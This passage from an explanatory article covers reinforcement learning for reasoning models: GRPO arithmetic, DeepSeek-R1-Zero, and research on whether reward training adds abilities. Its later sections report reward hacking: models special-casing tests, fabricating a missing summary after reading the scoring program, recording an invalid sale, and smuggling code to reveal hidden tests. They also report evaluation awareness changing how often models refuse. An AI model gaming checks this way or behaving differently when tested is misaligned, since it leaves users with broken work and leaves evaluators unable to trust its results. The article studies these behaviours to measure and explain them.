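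At the start of an update, ρ is 1, so each token changes the weights by the amount it would if the attempt were ordinary training text, multiplied by the advantage. In the earlier example about tea, a token with a probability of 0.25 had a slope of −0.75 when it was the right one. In a correct attempt, that slope becomes −1.30, so the token's score rises faster than it would with ordinary training text. In a wrong attempt, it becomes +0.43, and the score falls.

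An older rule, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect at each point. This is hard in a long solution because the first model may later correct what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. DeepSeek found that carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO on mathematics, so GRPO's main benefit is that it needs less computation.

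### How a method earns credit without a teacher

The reward depends only on the final answer, but it can change how the model works. Suppose all sixteen attempts begin with the same word. That word gets four pushes of +1.73 and twelve of −0.58, which cancel, so its probability stays the same. Now suppose that four attempts substitute the answer back into the equation to check it, and three of these are correct. The checking step gets about 3 × 1.73 − 0.58, or +4.62. Not checking gets about −4.62, because only one of the other twelve attempts is correct. The model becomes more likely to check its answers, even though the program that sets the rewards has no rule about checking.

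The same arithmetic also rewards bad steps. If one of the four correct attempts contains two mistakes that cancel out, every token in it gets +1.73, including the mistakes. Over thousands of problems, helpful steps appear in correct attempts more often than unhelpful ones, so the errors in credit should mostly average out. This is a slow way to learn, which is why the method needs so many attempts.

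DeepSeek tried scoring each step separately, which would seem more efficient. Its researchers abandoned this method for R1 because they could not clearly define a step in general reasoning or reliably judge whether an unfinished solution was on the right track. A model that judged the steps would also have been open to reward hacking, so they used only fixed rules to score reasoning problems.

### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero experiment

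Developers usually train a base model on well-written example answers before they apply rewards. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that human examples might limit what the model tried, so they skipped this stage to see what rewards alone would do. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights, and called the result R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the experiment, and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature* that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

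Every problem came with the same short instruction, which told the model to reason first and then answer, and to put each part between designated markers. The instruction did not describe what good reasoning looks like. The model also received a reward for using the markers, with the same weight as the reward for a correct answer. Once all sixteen attempts use the markers, this reward raises every total equally and no longer affects the advantages.

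The run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. It took 198 hours on 512 Nvidia processors. DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000, based on a rental price of $2 per processor-hour and excluding the cost of pretraining V3-Base.

The main measure was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of sixteen answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. On MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, accuracy quickly reached 90 to 95% on the easiest levels and stayed there, while on the hardest level it rose from about 55% to 90%.

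Memorised answers could inflate these scores. DeepSeek took its mathematics training problems only from contests before 2023 and removed any text that shared a run of ten tokens with a test question or its solution. In mathematics alone, this removed about six million pretraining texts. The researchers acknowledge that the filter cannot catch paraphrases. The 2025 AIME was a better check because it took place after they had finished training. R1, the later model they built with R1-Zero's help, solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but conventional later training, solved 3.3, and human contestants averaged 6.2. Memorisation can hardly explain such a large difference on new problems.

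Some abilities that earned no reward got worse. On a test of how precisely a model follows instructions, V3-Base scored 58.6% and R1-Zero 46.6%. R1-Zero also mixed Chinese and English within a single solution, and the reward did not penalize this as long as the answer was right.

### Longer reasoning and self-checking

R1-Zero's solutions grew steadily longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Extra length helps if the model uses it to try another approach or find a mistake, and the reward favours length only as far as it leads to more correct answers. On 366 problems from 2024 contests, the finished R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Giving GPT-4o more attempts did not make up the difference. Taking its most common answer from 64 attempts raised its score on the 2024 AIME only from 9.3% to 13.4%,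 because each attempt started from scratch and could not correct the others.

The model also began to question its own work. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version broke off, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the beginning. Three people listed words that suggest self-checking, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and their use rose five- to sevenfold during training. This is a rough measure because the solutions were also getting longer, and the list includes "but" and "however", which don't always signal a check.

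The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as a change in how the model reasons. But at step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum solution length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they attribute a jump in accuracy and length at that step to the higher limit. The higher limit may well explain part of the increase in "wait" too, since a model with more room can start again.

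DeepSeek never gave R1-Zero an example of self-checking during this training. But the pretraining text contained a lot of worked mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so the rewards may have strengthened weak habits that V3-Base already had.

To make R1's reasoning more readable, DeepSeek trained the model on thousands of examples that people and another model had rewritten in a conversational style. This reduced accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 77.9% to 59.0%, but further training with rewards and examples raised it to 79.8%. R1 uses "I" far more often than R1-Zero does, and the researchers warn that this lively style mostly reflects their design choices and may lead users to trust the model too much.

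### OpenAI's reasoning models

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, four months before R1. The company's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says that large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to "think productively using its chain of thought". It places o1 in the 89th percentile on competitive programming problems and among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME. In an OpenAI forum talk of the same name (2024), three of the company's researchers said that o1 breaks problems into smaller steps and corrects its errors. A podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, compares the training to that of AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by playing games and learning from who won. Sequoia also acknowledges that o1 is better at mathematics than at writing essays, as one would expect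 if its rewards came mostly from problems with checkable answers.

These accounts match what DeepSeek saw in R1-Zero, though OpenAI did not publish its reward rules or update formula. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, and o1 scored 79.2%. DeepSeek reached this similar result with a method it disclosed, which makes OpenAI's explanation more believable but does not prove that the two companies used the same method. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), one AI researcher called R1 "quite influential" on other reinforcement-learning work that year.

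In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI had recruited three former medallists to grade the solutions. Olympiad problems require proofs several pages long, which a program cannot grade by matching a number. DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training for this reason. Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, credited advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing time per problem, and said the result had required going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards. OpenAI did not explain at the time how it had scored proofs during training.

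### From measuring models to training them

Exams are convenient training material because their problems and answers are already written. DeepSeekMath, the 2024 model for which DeepSeek developed GRPO, was trained with rewards on about 144,000 questions related to MATH and GSM8K, OpenAI's set of grade-school arithmetic problems. The rewards came from a trained model rather than an automatic check. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose by 6.4 and 4.2 percentage points on two Chinese mathematics tests that DeepSeek had held out of the reward training.

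For R1, DeepSeek assembled a much wider collection of problems that a program could check:

| Kind of problem | Number | How the program checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| School and contest mathematics | 26,000 | Compares it with the stored answer |
| Programming contests | 17,000 | Runs the code on hidden test cases |
| Bugs in real software | 8,000 | Runs the software's own tests |
| Physics, chemistry, biology and other sciences | 22,000 | Compares the chosen option |
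| Logic puzzles | 15,000 | Compares it with the stored answer |

The science questions are all multiple choice, with four to eight options. A model that guesses among four options will be right in about 4 of 16 attempts, and each lucky guess gets the same +1.73 that a sound solution gets in the worked example. So a right answer on one of these questions is weaker evidence of good reasoning than a right answer on the AIME.

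A reward can also be based on how closely a model's software repair matches the one that programmers actually made. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, describes a system called SWE-RL that uses this method. The trained model solved 41.0% of the problems in a benchmark of real software faults. The comparison is quick because it doesn't require running the program, but it can penalise a good repair that looks different from the programmers' version.

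When no suitable exam exists, developers can build an environment, such as the practice bank website described earlier. According to Kantrowitz, it has to allow for almost every step a model might take, so each new kind of task requires a lot of work. Chetan Rane, who runs this part of Scale AI's business, told Kantrowitz that some AI companies were concentrating on programming and others on office work or consumers, and that their models were growing less alike as a result.

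Once a company trains on an exam, the score on that exam stops being an independent measure of ability. Contests that set new problems every year are useful because developers can train on old problems and test on new ones, as DeepSeek did with the 2025 AIME.

### How much of training uses rewards

In early 2025 this phase used little computing compared with pretraining. R1-Zero's run took about 101,000 processor-hours, about 4% of the roughly 2.8 million that DeepSeek had reported for training V3 on the same kind of processor.

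Reinforcement learning's share of computing power has probably grown a great deal from that 4%. By February 2026, most of Scale AI's training work involved reinforcement learning. Rane said it needs much more computing than earlier methods because each attempt at a task takes many calculations. The size of the increase is hard to estimate, since Scale AI is only one supplier and a count of its projects doesn't measure computing power.

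### What the method needs

A check has to be quick because the program may run it millions of times. Comparing two numbers takes almost no time, but testing a change to a large piece of software can take long enough to slow the training. DeepSeek says this is why it used few software tasks, and R1 scored 49.2% on a benchmark of real software faults, only modestly better than V3's 42.0%.

The check also has to be correct. Suppose the answer key for a problem contains a mistake, twelve of sixteen attempts reach the true answer, and four make the same mistake as the key. Each of those four gets +1.73 and each correct attempt gets −0.58, so the model learns to repeat the error. Programs are harder to check than numbers because a faulty program can pass a weak set of tests. For several thousand contest problems whose original tests were not public, DeepSeek used another of its models to write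 new tests. Its researchers kept only the tests that known correct programs passed, and from those chose ones that caught known faulty programs. Tests must also be hard to cheat, because training reinforces any trick that passes them.

Finally, the model must sometimes succeed. If it has a 10% chance of solving a problem, at least one of sixteen attempts will be correct 81% of the time. At 1% this happens 15% of the time, and at 0.1% less than 2% of the time, so nearly all of the computing goes to groups of attempts that teach the model nothing. Using 64 attempts raises the 15% figure to 47%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook-style guide, notes that developers often use far more attempts per problem with GRPO than with other rules, because GRPO judges each attempt only against the others in its group.

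V3-Base already solved 15.6% of the 2024 AIME problems before it received any rewards, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. In DeepSeek's earlier trials, models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights consistently failed to improve on the AIME. Their solutions grew longer but became repetitive. But size was not the only obstacle. DeepSeek later applied about 10,000 steps of the same training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that the Chinese company Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions.

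## Whether score training adds abilities or draws out existing ones

Rewards raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's base model on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. They may have taught the model new methods, or they may have made it reliably find solutions that it could already find occasionally. If rewards only make rare successes common, training a model on research problems can bring out discoveries that were already within the base model's reach, but anything further depends on better pretraining.

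### Success within k tries

An ordinary test score can't separate the two explanations, because it measures how often a model succeeds and not whether it can succeed at all. Researchers therefore let the model try each problem k times and count the problem as solved if at least one attempt is right. They call this measure pass@k. If the model succeeds on a single try with probability p, its chance of at least one success is

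1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries has a 23% chance of at least one success in 256 tries and a 64% chance in 1,024. Suppose training with rewards raises its success rate on a single try from 0.1% to 50%. Its chance of at least one success in 1,024 tries then rises only from 64% to almost 100%. So if training merely makes existing successes more frequent, the trained model should be far ahead on one try, and the base model should catch up as the number of tries grows, whereas a model that has learned something new should stay ahead.

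A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so any base model has some chance of producing a correct solution, and "can solve" always means "can solve within some number of tries". Even 1,024 failures in a row show only that the success rate is probably below 0.3%. Lucky guesses cause the opposite error, making a model look more capable than it is. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that picks one at random has a 0.1% chance of being right on each try and a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. Ruling out lucky guesses requires someone to read the solutions.

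### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, which had 7 to 32 billion weights, to versions that other researchers had trained with rewards. On six sets of mathematics problems, the trained models did better when each model had one try per problem. The base models caught up when given tens or hundreds of tries, and usually overtook the trained models with more. On one set, the largest base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 tries. Results were similar for programming problems and questions about images.

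The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection and on 500 problems from MATH. These are the percentages it solved:

| Training steps | Competition problems, 1 try | Competition problems, 256 tries | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
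| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The score on one try more than doubled on both tests, while the score on 256 tries hardly changed at first and then fell slightly. These results are more mixed than the paper's summary, which says base models always score higher when given many tries. On MATH, all six reward-training methods compared in the paper produced models that scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 tries. The early part of training is better described as showing no clear change than as a loss.

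To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the problems that the models rarely solved. On grade-school arithmetic, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On the 2024 AIME, after the researchers removed problems that a model could guess, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six they could judge. Their judging may have been generous. One of the two base-model solutions that they print as correct reaches the right answer, 73, only because two addition errors cancel out. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905.

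Further training could take a model beyond its base model's abilities. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every value of k. It seems that a model can learn new methods by imitating a stronger model, and that training on rewards alone mostly did not teach them in these experiments.

Making successes more frequent can still be valuable in research, especially when attempts are hard to check. A laboratory with a program that recognises correct proofs can run a base model 1,024 times and keep the one proof that passes. Without such a check, one good idea among 1,023 bad ones is nearly worthless, and a model that is right half the time is a real advance.

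### Problems gained and problems lost

The models in Yue and colleagues' study had fairly short training runs, which left open whether much longer training would eventually beat the base model. Nvidia's developers trained their ProRL models for longer, with several measures to keep the models trying varied solutions, and reported that this expanded what the models could solve. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested those models with up to 16,384 tries. Four of its eight researchers had also worked on ProRL, so they had little reason to be hostile to it.

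They compared the models question by question, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average. Of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model and its starting model both solved 2,388, and neither solved 793. The trained model solved 48 that its starting model did not, and failed on 175 that its starting model solved. Luck produces some such changes, since a question with a success rate of 1 in 4,096 will be solved at least once in only 63% of runs of 4,096 tries. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain 48 gains and 175 losses.

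Score training can greatly improve one-try accuracy on puzzles the starting model could already solve with enough tries. On a hard version of graph colouring, a type of puzzle, the first ProRL model was right 96% of the time on one try and its starting model 12%, but with 2,048 tries both solved every puzzle. On a leg-counting task, the trained model led by 28% to 4% on one try but trailed by 30% to 40% at 1,024. On three other kinds of puzzle, it kept its lead at every number of tries tested, so training did add some ability there.

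One reason for the losses may be that trained models produce fewer different answers. Wu and colleagues drew 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and found that training reduced the variety of final answers from the equivalent of choosing evenly among about 3.7 answers to about 1.9. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. On exam questions, the gain in accuracy is worth the loss of variety. A model that works on open research problems may need the unlikely attempts that this training discourages, although nobody has measured how much their loss matters there.

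### Problems the base model never solves

A model learns nothing from rewards on a problem if all its attempts fail. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to address this. They gave each of five models 256 tries at every training problem and sorted the problems by how many tries the first success took. They picked 20 problems near the limit of what each model could do, ten that it had solved only after more than 32 tries and ten that it had never solved. A stronger model wrote solutions to these, the weaker model trained on those solutions, and ordinary reward training followed. The researchers repeated the cycle three times.

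On three mathematics tests, ordinary reward training lowered the average score on 256 tries by 0.5 points, while training with the extra solutions raised it by 9.8 points. This agrees with the earlier results and shows that a few dozen well-chosen solutions can raise the limit considerably. But the new methods came from the stronger model. For an unsolved research problem, no stronger model has the solution, so a company would have to rely on human hints or solutions to related problems.

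*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) offers the best evidence that score training adds abilities. It describes training models to solve puzzles by writing small programs and to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. For a long stretch almost no program passed all its tests, and then the success rate rose abruptly. This happened with models from two families, one with 4 billion weights and one with 14 billion, and the researchers concluded that models can discover new strategies through rewards. In one run, however, further training eventually wrecked the model's performance.

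A long flat stretch does not prove that the base model had no chance of success. A training run makes far more attempts than a pass@k test. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million, so if all the problems were equally hard, a solution with a one-in-a-million chance would turn up about five times. The same solution would almost certainly not appear in a test with 1,024 tries.

Rewards can also teach a model to combine steps that it rarely takes. Suppose a hard problem requires two unusual steps, and the base model takes each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so it takes both about once in a million tries. Training on easier problems that need only one of the steps could raise each probability to 1/2, and the model would then solve the hard problem about once in four tries. The base model could already take each step, but users would say that the trained model had gained an ability. Whether research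 problems break down in this way is an open question, and probably a more useful one than whether the base model's probability of solving them was exactly zero.

### Random rewards

If rewards mainly bring out existing habits, even uninformative rewards might raise scores. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual check with others, some of them deliberately useless. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, started at 49.4% and rose by these amounts:

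| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss carried no information about the mathematics, but they produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The same treatment mostly had no effect on Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

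Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to a habit of writing solutions as Python code without running it. Before training, about 65% of the model's solutions used this style, and 60.9% of those were right, against 28.0% of the others. After training with any of the rewards, about 90% or more used it. This can't explain the whole effect, because if the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, the rise to 90% would have added only about eight percentage points to overall accuracy.

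A 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to the clipping rule in GRPO, which can favour whatever the model already prefers. Suppose the limit is a 20% increase. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, because 1.0 is only 11% higher. A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches it at 0.12, and from then on only attempts with negative advantages still change its probability. Random rewards would therefore hold back rare choices more than common ones.

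Other researchers suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that when the model was shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) reports a test on newly generated arithmetic problems, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B can't have seen. Correct rewards improved its performance steadily, random rewards gave unstable results, and rewards for wrong answers made its performance collapse. Shao and colleagues' own figures also suggest memorisation. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the models, correct rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

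The dispute is not over. *Checking the Checkers* also cites work that found that the clipping effect was too small to matter and that random rewards improved models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training OLMo, Qwen and Llama models on prompts made of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin tosses. In all three, the results differed sharply depending on whether the random tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper proposes using random rewards to measure what a model can already do.

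A laboratory that trains a model on research problems could train a second copy with random rewards as a control, and credit the real rewards only with the difference in performance. It should also measure the gain on problems newer than the model, since almost any reward can look useful on older ones.

### Pachocki's view

Pachocki accepts that new methods can blur the line between pretraining and later training, but he still sees later training as drawing out what the base model can already do. Most of the experiments fit this view. In them, the trained models mainly solved problems that the base models could also solve with more tries, and some models improved even when the rewards carried no information.

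The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiments used open models with at most 32 billion weights and OpenAI has published no such comparison for its own. If Pachocki is right, the base model's loss limits what training on research problems can achieve, however long the training continues. In that case, the base model could already solve the open mathematical problems that OpenAI's model began to solve at a loss of about 0.76, though perhaps with a tiny probability per try. OpenAI could check this by giving the base model many thousands of tries at one of those problems and using proof-checking software to find any successes.

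### From protein folding to other reasoning

A model can also gain abilities through transfer, in which training on one kind of problem improves performance on another. Science has a large supply of solved problems, and Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a well-known one, protein folding, in *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a particular shape, and biologists have recorded many of these shapes. A program can use each recorded shape to calculate the answers to simple questions, such as whether units 23 and 147 touch.

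The researchers took 1,000 proteins and wrote 12 questions about each, nearly all with two or three possible answers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an Alibaba model with nine billion weights, using ordinary prediction loss on the answer tokens and a second loss that measured how well the protein's shape could be read from the model's internal numbers. They did not use reinforcement learning. They then removed everything related to proteins and gave the model 76,725 questions from ten tests of spatial, graph, scientific and mixed reasoning. Average accuracy rose from 45.09% to 48.33%, with average gains on all ten tests, and the three training runs agreed closely.

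Three controls tested other explanations for the gain. Training the model only to copy answers in the same format changed the average by −0.09 points, and training it on answers that belonged to other proteins changed it by −0.27. Training it on answers from a single random arrangement of points, unrelated to the proteins, raised the average by 0.92 points. Real protein shapes therefore mattered, though any consistent geometry also helped a little.

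The gain was largest on a hard test about graphs (6.83 points) and a test of spatial puzzles (6.10). On SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, it was 1.03 points, less than the gains from two controls, the random arrangement (2.36) and the shuffled answers (2.53). On Lab-Bench, a test of laboratory work, two controls also did better than the real proteins. SciBench and Lab-Bench are the tests closest to research, and the study provides no evidence that protein folding itself helped on either.

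Larger Qwen models gained less. Training on the protein questions alone raised the average by 5.41 points in a model with two billion weights, 4.84 with four billion and 3.22 with nine billion. This suggests that a leading model might gain less, though three sizes are too few to be sure. The same training raised the average by 1.53 points in a model from another family and by almost nothing in Google's Gemma 4. The gain grew with the number of proteins up to 2,000, where it reached 3.70 points, but fell to 3.02 at 4,000.

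The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports that the training appears to make a model better "at everything else", but ten tests can't support so broad a claim. Liu and colleagues are more careful, leaving open whether the model gained reusable reasoning, used its existing skills more reliably, or got better at giving answers in the expected form. The last is a real possibility because scoring programs can be particular about form. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), which examines the same problem in reward-trained models, describes a program for scoring multiple-choice questions that searches the text for a letter if the model's final answer isn't a letter. A model can gain points on such tests by changing where it writes its answer.

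The study is mildly encouraging for a company with a store of solved research problems. A cheap training run of 375 steps raised scores outside its own subject by three points, but that is small compared with the gains reward training produces on the kinds of problems used in training.

### Uneven skill

Training on checkable problems can also leave a model very strong in some subjects and surprisingly weak in others, which researchers call jaggedness. R1-Zero, for instance, became much better at mathematics and worse at following instructions. The Economist raises the worry that working through scientific problems will increase this unevenness. An unnamed person at an AI company told the magazine that whether such models become generally competent is an "existential" question.

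Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, expects less unevenness. He relies on the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that large, general systems have repeatedly beaten systems designed for one task. OpenAI therefore tries to build one model for all tasks, while Google DeepMind has also succeeded with specialised systems such as its protein-folding program, AlphaFold. The bitter lesson is a good argument for a general design, but it doesn't show that practice on theorems will make a general model better at chemistry.

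Scale AI's experience points the other way. Kantrowitz writes that reinforcement learning tends not to generalise well to situations outside a model's training. In the same article, Chetan Rane of Scale AI makes a milder claim. "There's proof that some amount of generalization happens," he said, "but there are fundamental limitations." Scale AI sells practice environments and will sell more of them if each new task needs its own, but its staff also see a great deal of this training, so his remark deserves some weight.

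In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever made a related complaint. He was puzzled that models did so well on difficult evaluations while their economic effect lagged far behind. His example was a coding assistant that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user points out the second. He suggested that companies want good results at launch, so they choose reinforcement-learning tasks with the evaluations in mind. If the models also generalise poorly, this would produce high scores but weaker practical use. He compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, but is less likely to have a good career than one who practised for 100 hours and did well.

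Sutskever gave no measurements to support his explanation, and models have since become much better at long practical tasks. The overnight experiments with GPT-5.5 would have been hard to imagine with the models he was describing. That progress could have come from better generalisation or simply from companies training models on more kinds of work. If generalisation has improved, training on mathematics, where problems and checks are plentiful, should help in biology as well. If it has not, each science needs its own supply of problems with quick and reliable checks, and the sciences that lack them will fall behind.

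## Unwanted behaviour learned from the same scores

A quick check can reinforce the wrong behaviour, because reward training strengthens whatever passes it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes an early example from a boat-racing game. The program playing it earned points for hitting targets along the course and learned to hit the same ones over and over instead of finishing the race.

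### Goodhart's law

This kind of reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of training with rewards, states the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs. One passes the tests by a trick. The other 999 are genuine attempts, and 100 of them are correct and pass. About 99% of the passing programs are therefore correct. But the trick works every time, while a genuine attempt works about one time in ten, so training on passes increases use of the trick faster than it improves the genuine attempts. Eventually most passes may come from the trick, and the tests would then no longer measure programming skill.

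*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a formal definition of hackability that Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022. It compares two scoring rules, such as the share of problems on which a model passes the tests and the share it really solves. The pair is hackable if some change in behaviour raises the first score and lowers the second. For example, a model that solves 60% of the problems and fails the tests on the rest scores 60% on both rules. If it instead solves 40% and tricks the tests on another 50%, it scores 90% on the tests and 40% on real solutions. The definition is strict because one such change is enough, so almost any automatic check would count as hackable, as would measures such as citation counts. In practice, it matters more whether training would lead a model to make such a change.

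### Special-casing the tests

Suppose a model must write a program that finds the shortest route between two places on any map. The reward is 1 if the program passes three tests. The model can see the tests, and the correct answers are 14, 9 and 22 kilometres. The model could write a real search method, or it could write a program that recognises the three test maps and returns the matching answers. Both programs earn 1, but the second does not work on other maps. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) includes a policy for AI agents under which a method is reward hacking if it would not work on unseen inputs or in a different test environment.

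The update rule that DeepSeek used for R1 would favour the second program even though its reward is no higher. Suppose that 14 of 16 attempts try to write a real method and two of them pass, while the other two attempts special-case the tests and both pass. With four passes in 16 attempts, each pass has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The advantages of the special-casing attempts add up to 2 × 1.73 = +3.46, and those of the genuine attempts to 2 × 1.73 − 12 × 0.58, or about −3.46. The model therefore becomes less likely to try the real method. If this continues until all 16 attempts special-case the tests, every advantage is 0 and the rule no longer moves the model back towards the real method.

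Hard problems make this worse. If no genuine attempt succeeds and one of the 16 attempts uses a trick, that attempt gets an advantage of +3.87, the largest possible in a group of that size. Long training runs also give rare tricks, like rare solutions, many chances to appear.

### Cheating before and after reward training

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured how often finished models exploit such openings, using eight situations in which a model could get a high score by doing something its users would not want. In one, the model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty and the scoring program checked only the answers' format. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, read the scoring program and made up the missing summary. In another, a model could reach its sales quota only by recording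 an invalid sale. All the leading models tested, mostly from 2025, cheated at least sometimes in most of the situations.

They also compared four open models with reward-trained versions of the same models. The trained versions cheated more often in all four cases, by 32% to 170%. On average, cheating rose by 301% in the coding situations and by 43% in the others. Since these models had trained largely on mathematics and code, the cheating seems to be a learned behaviour that carries over most strongly to similar work. Part of the increase may come from greater ability, because some of the untrained models got stuck before they had a chance to cheat.

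### How cheating distorts measurements

Cheating can make it impossible to say how capable a model is. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the measurement uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model smuggled code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts:

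| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure probably underestimates a model that could have done the task properly, while counting it as a success gives credit for cheating. Excluding such attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also warned that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

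### Evaluation awareness

Training may encourage a model to work out how its answers will be scored, because this can help it earn a reward. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is probably being tested evaluation awareness. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of a model in one reinforcement-learning run. The figures come from a September 2025 paper by Apollo and OpenAI, for which Apollo could read the models' written reasoning. In one example, the model considered that the scoring might reward it for declining a request.

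According to OpenAI's later analysis, quoted in *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, this run was part of o3's training and came before any safety training. It was meant to improve abilities, so nobody was teaching the model to spot tests. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning about grading and oversight also increased during such training in newer models, in games as well as in safety tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* found that Olmo 3, an open model, almost never said it was being tested during pretraining. This suggests that later training matters more, but it does not prove that rewards are the cause, because developers also change the training text between phases.

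Evaluation awareness makes safety tests less informative. The Olmo work summarises earlier research in which models mentioned a possible test in about 3 to 6% of their answers, and in those cases refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. With an 18-point increase in the affected answers, the average refusal rate would rise by 0.9 points if 5% of answers were affected and by 3.7 points if 20.6% were. These calculations count only answers in which the model mentions a possible test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six of the open models it examined distinguish internally between tests and ordinary use. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

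### From cheating on code to other misconduct

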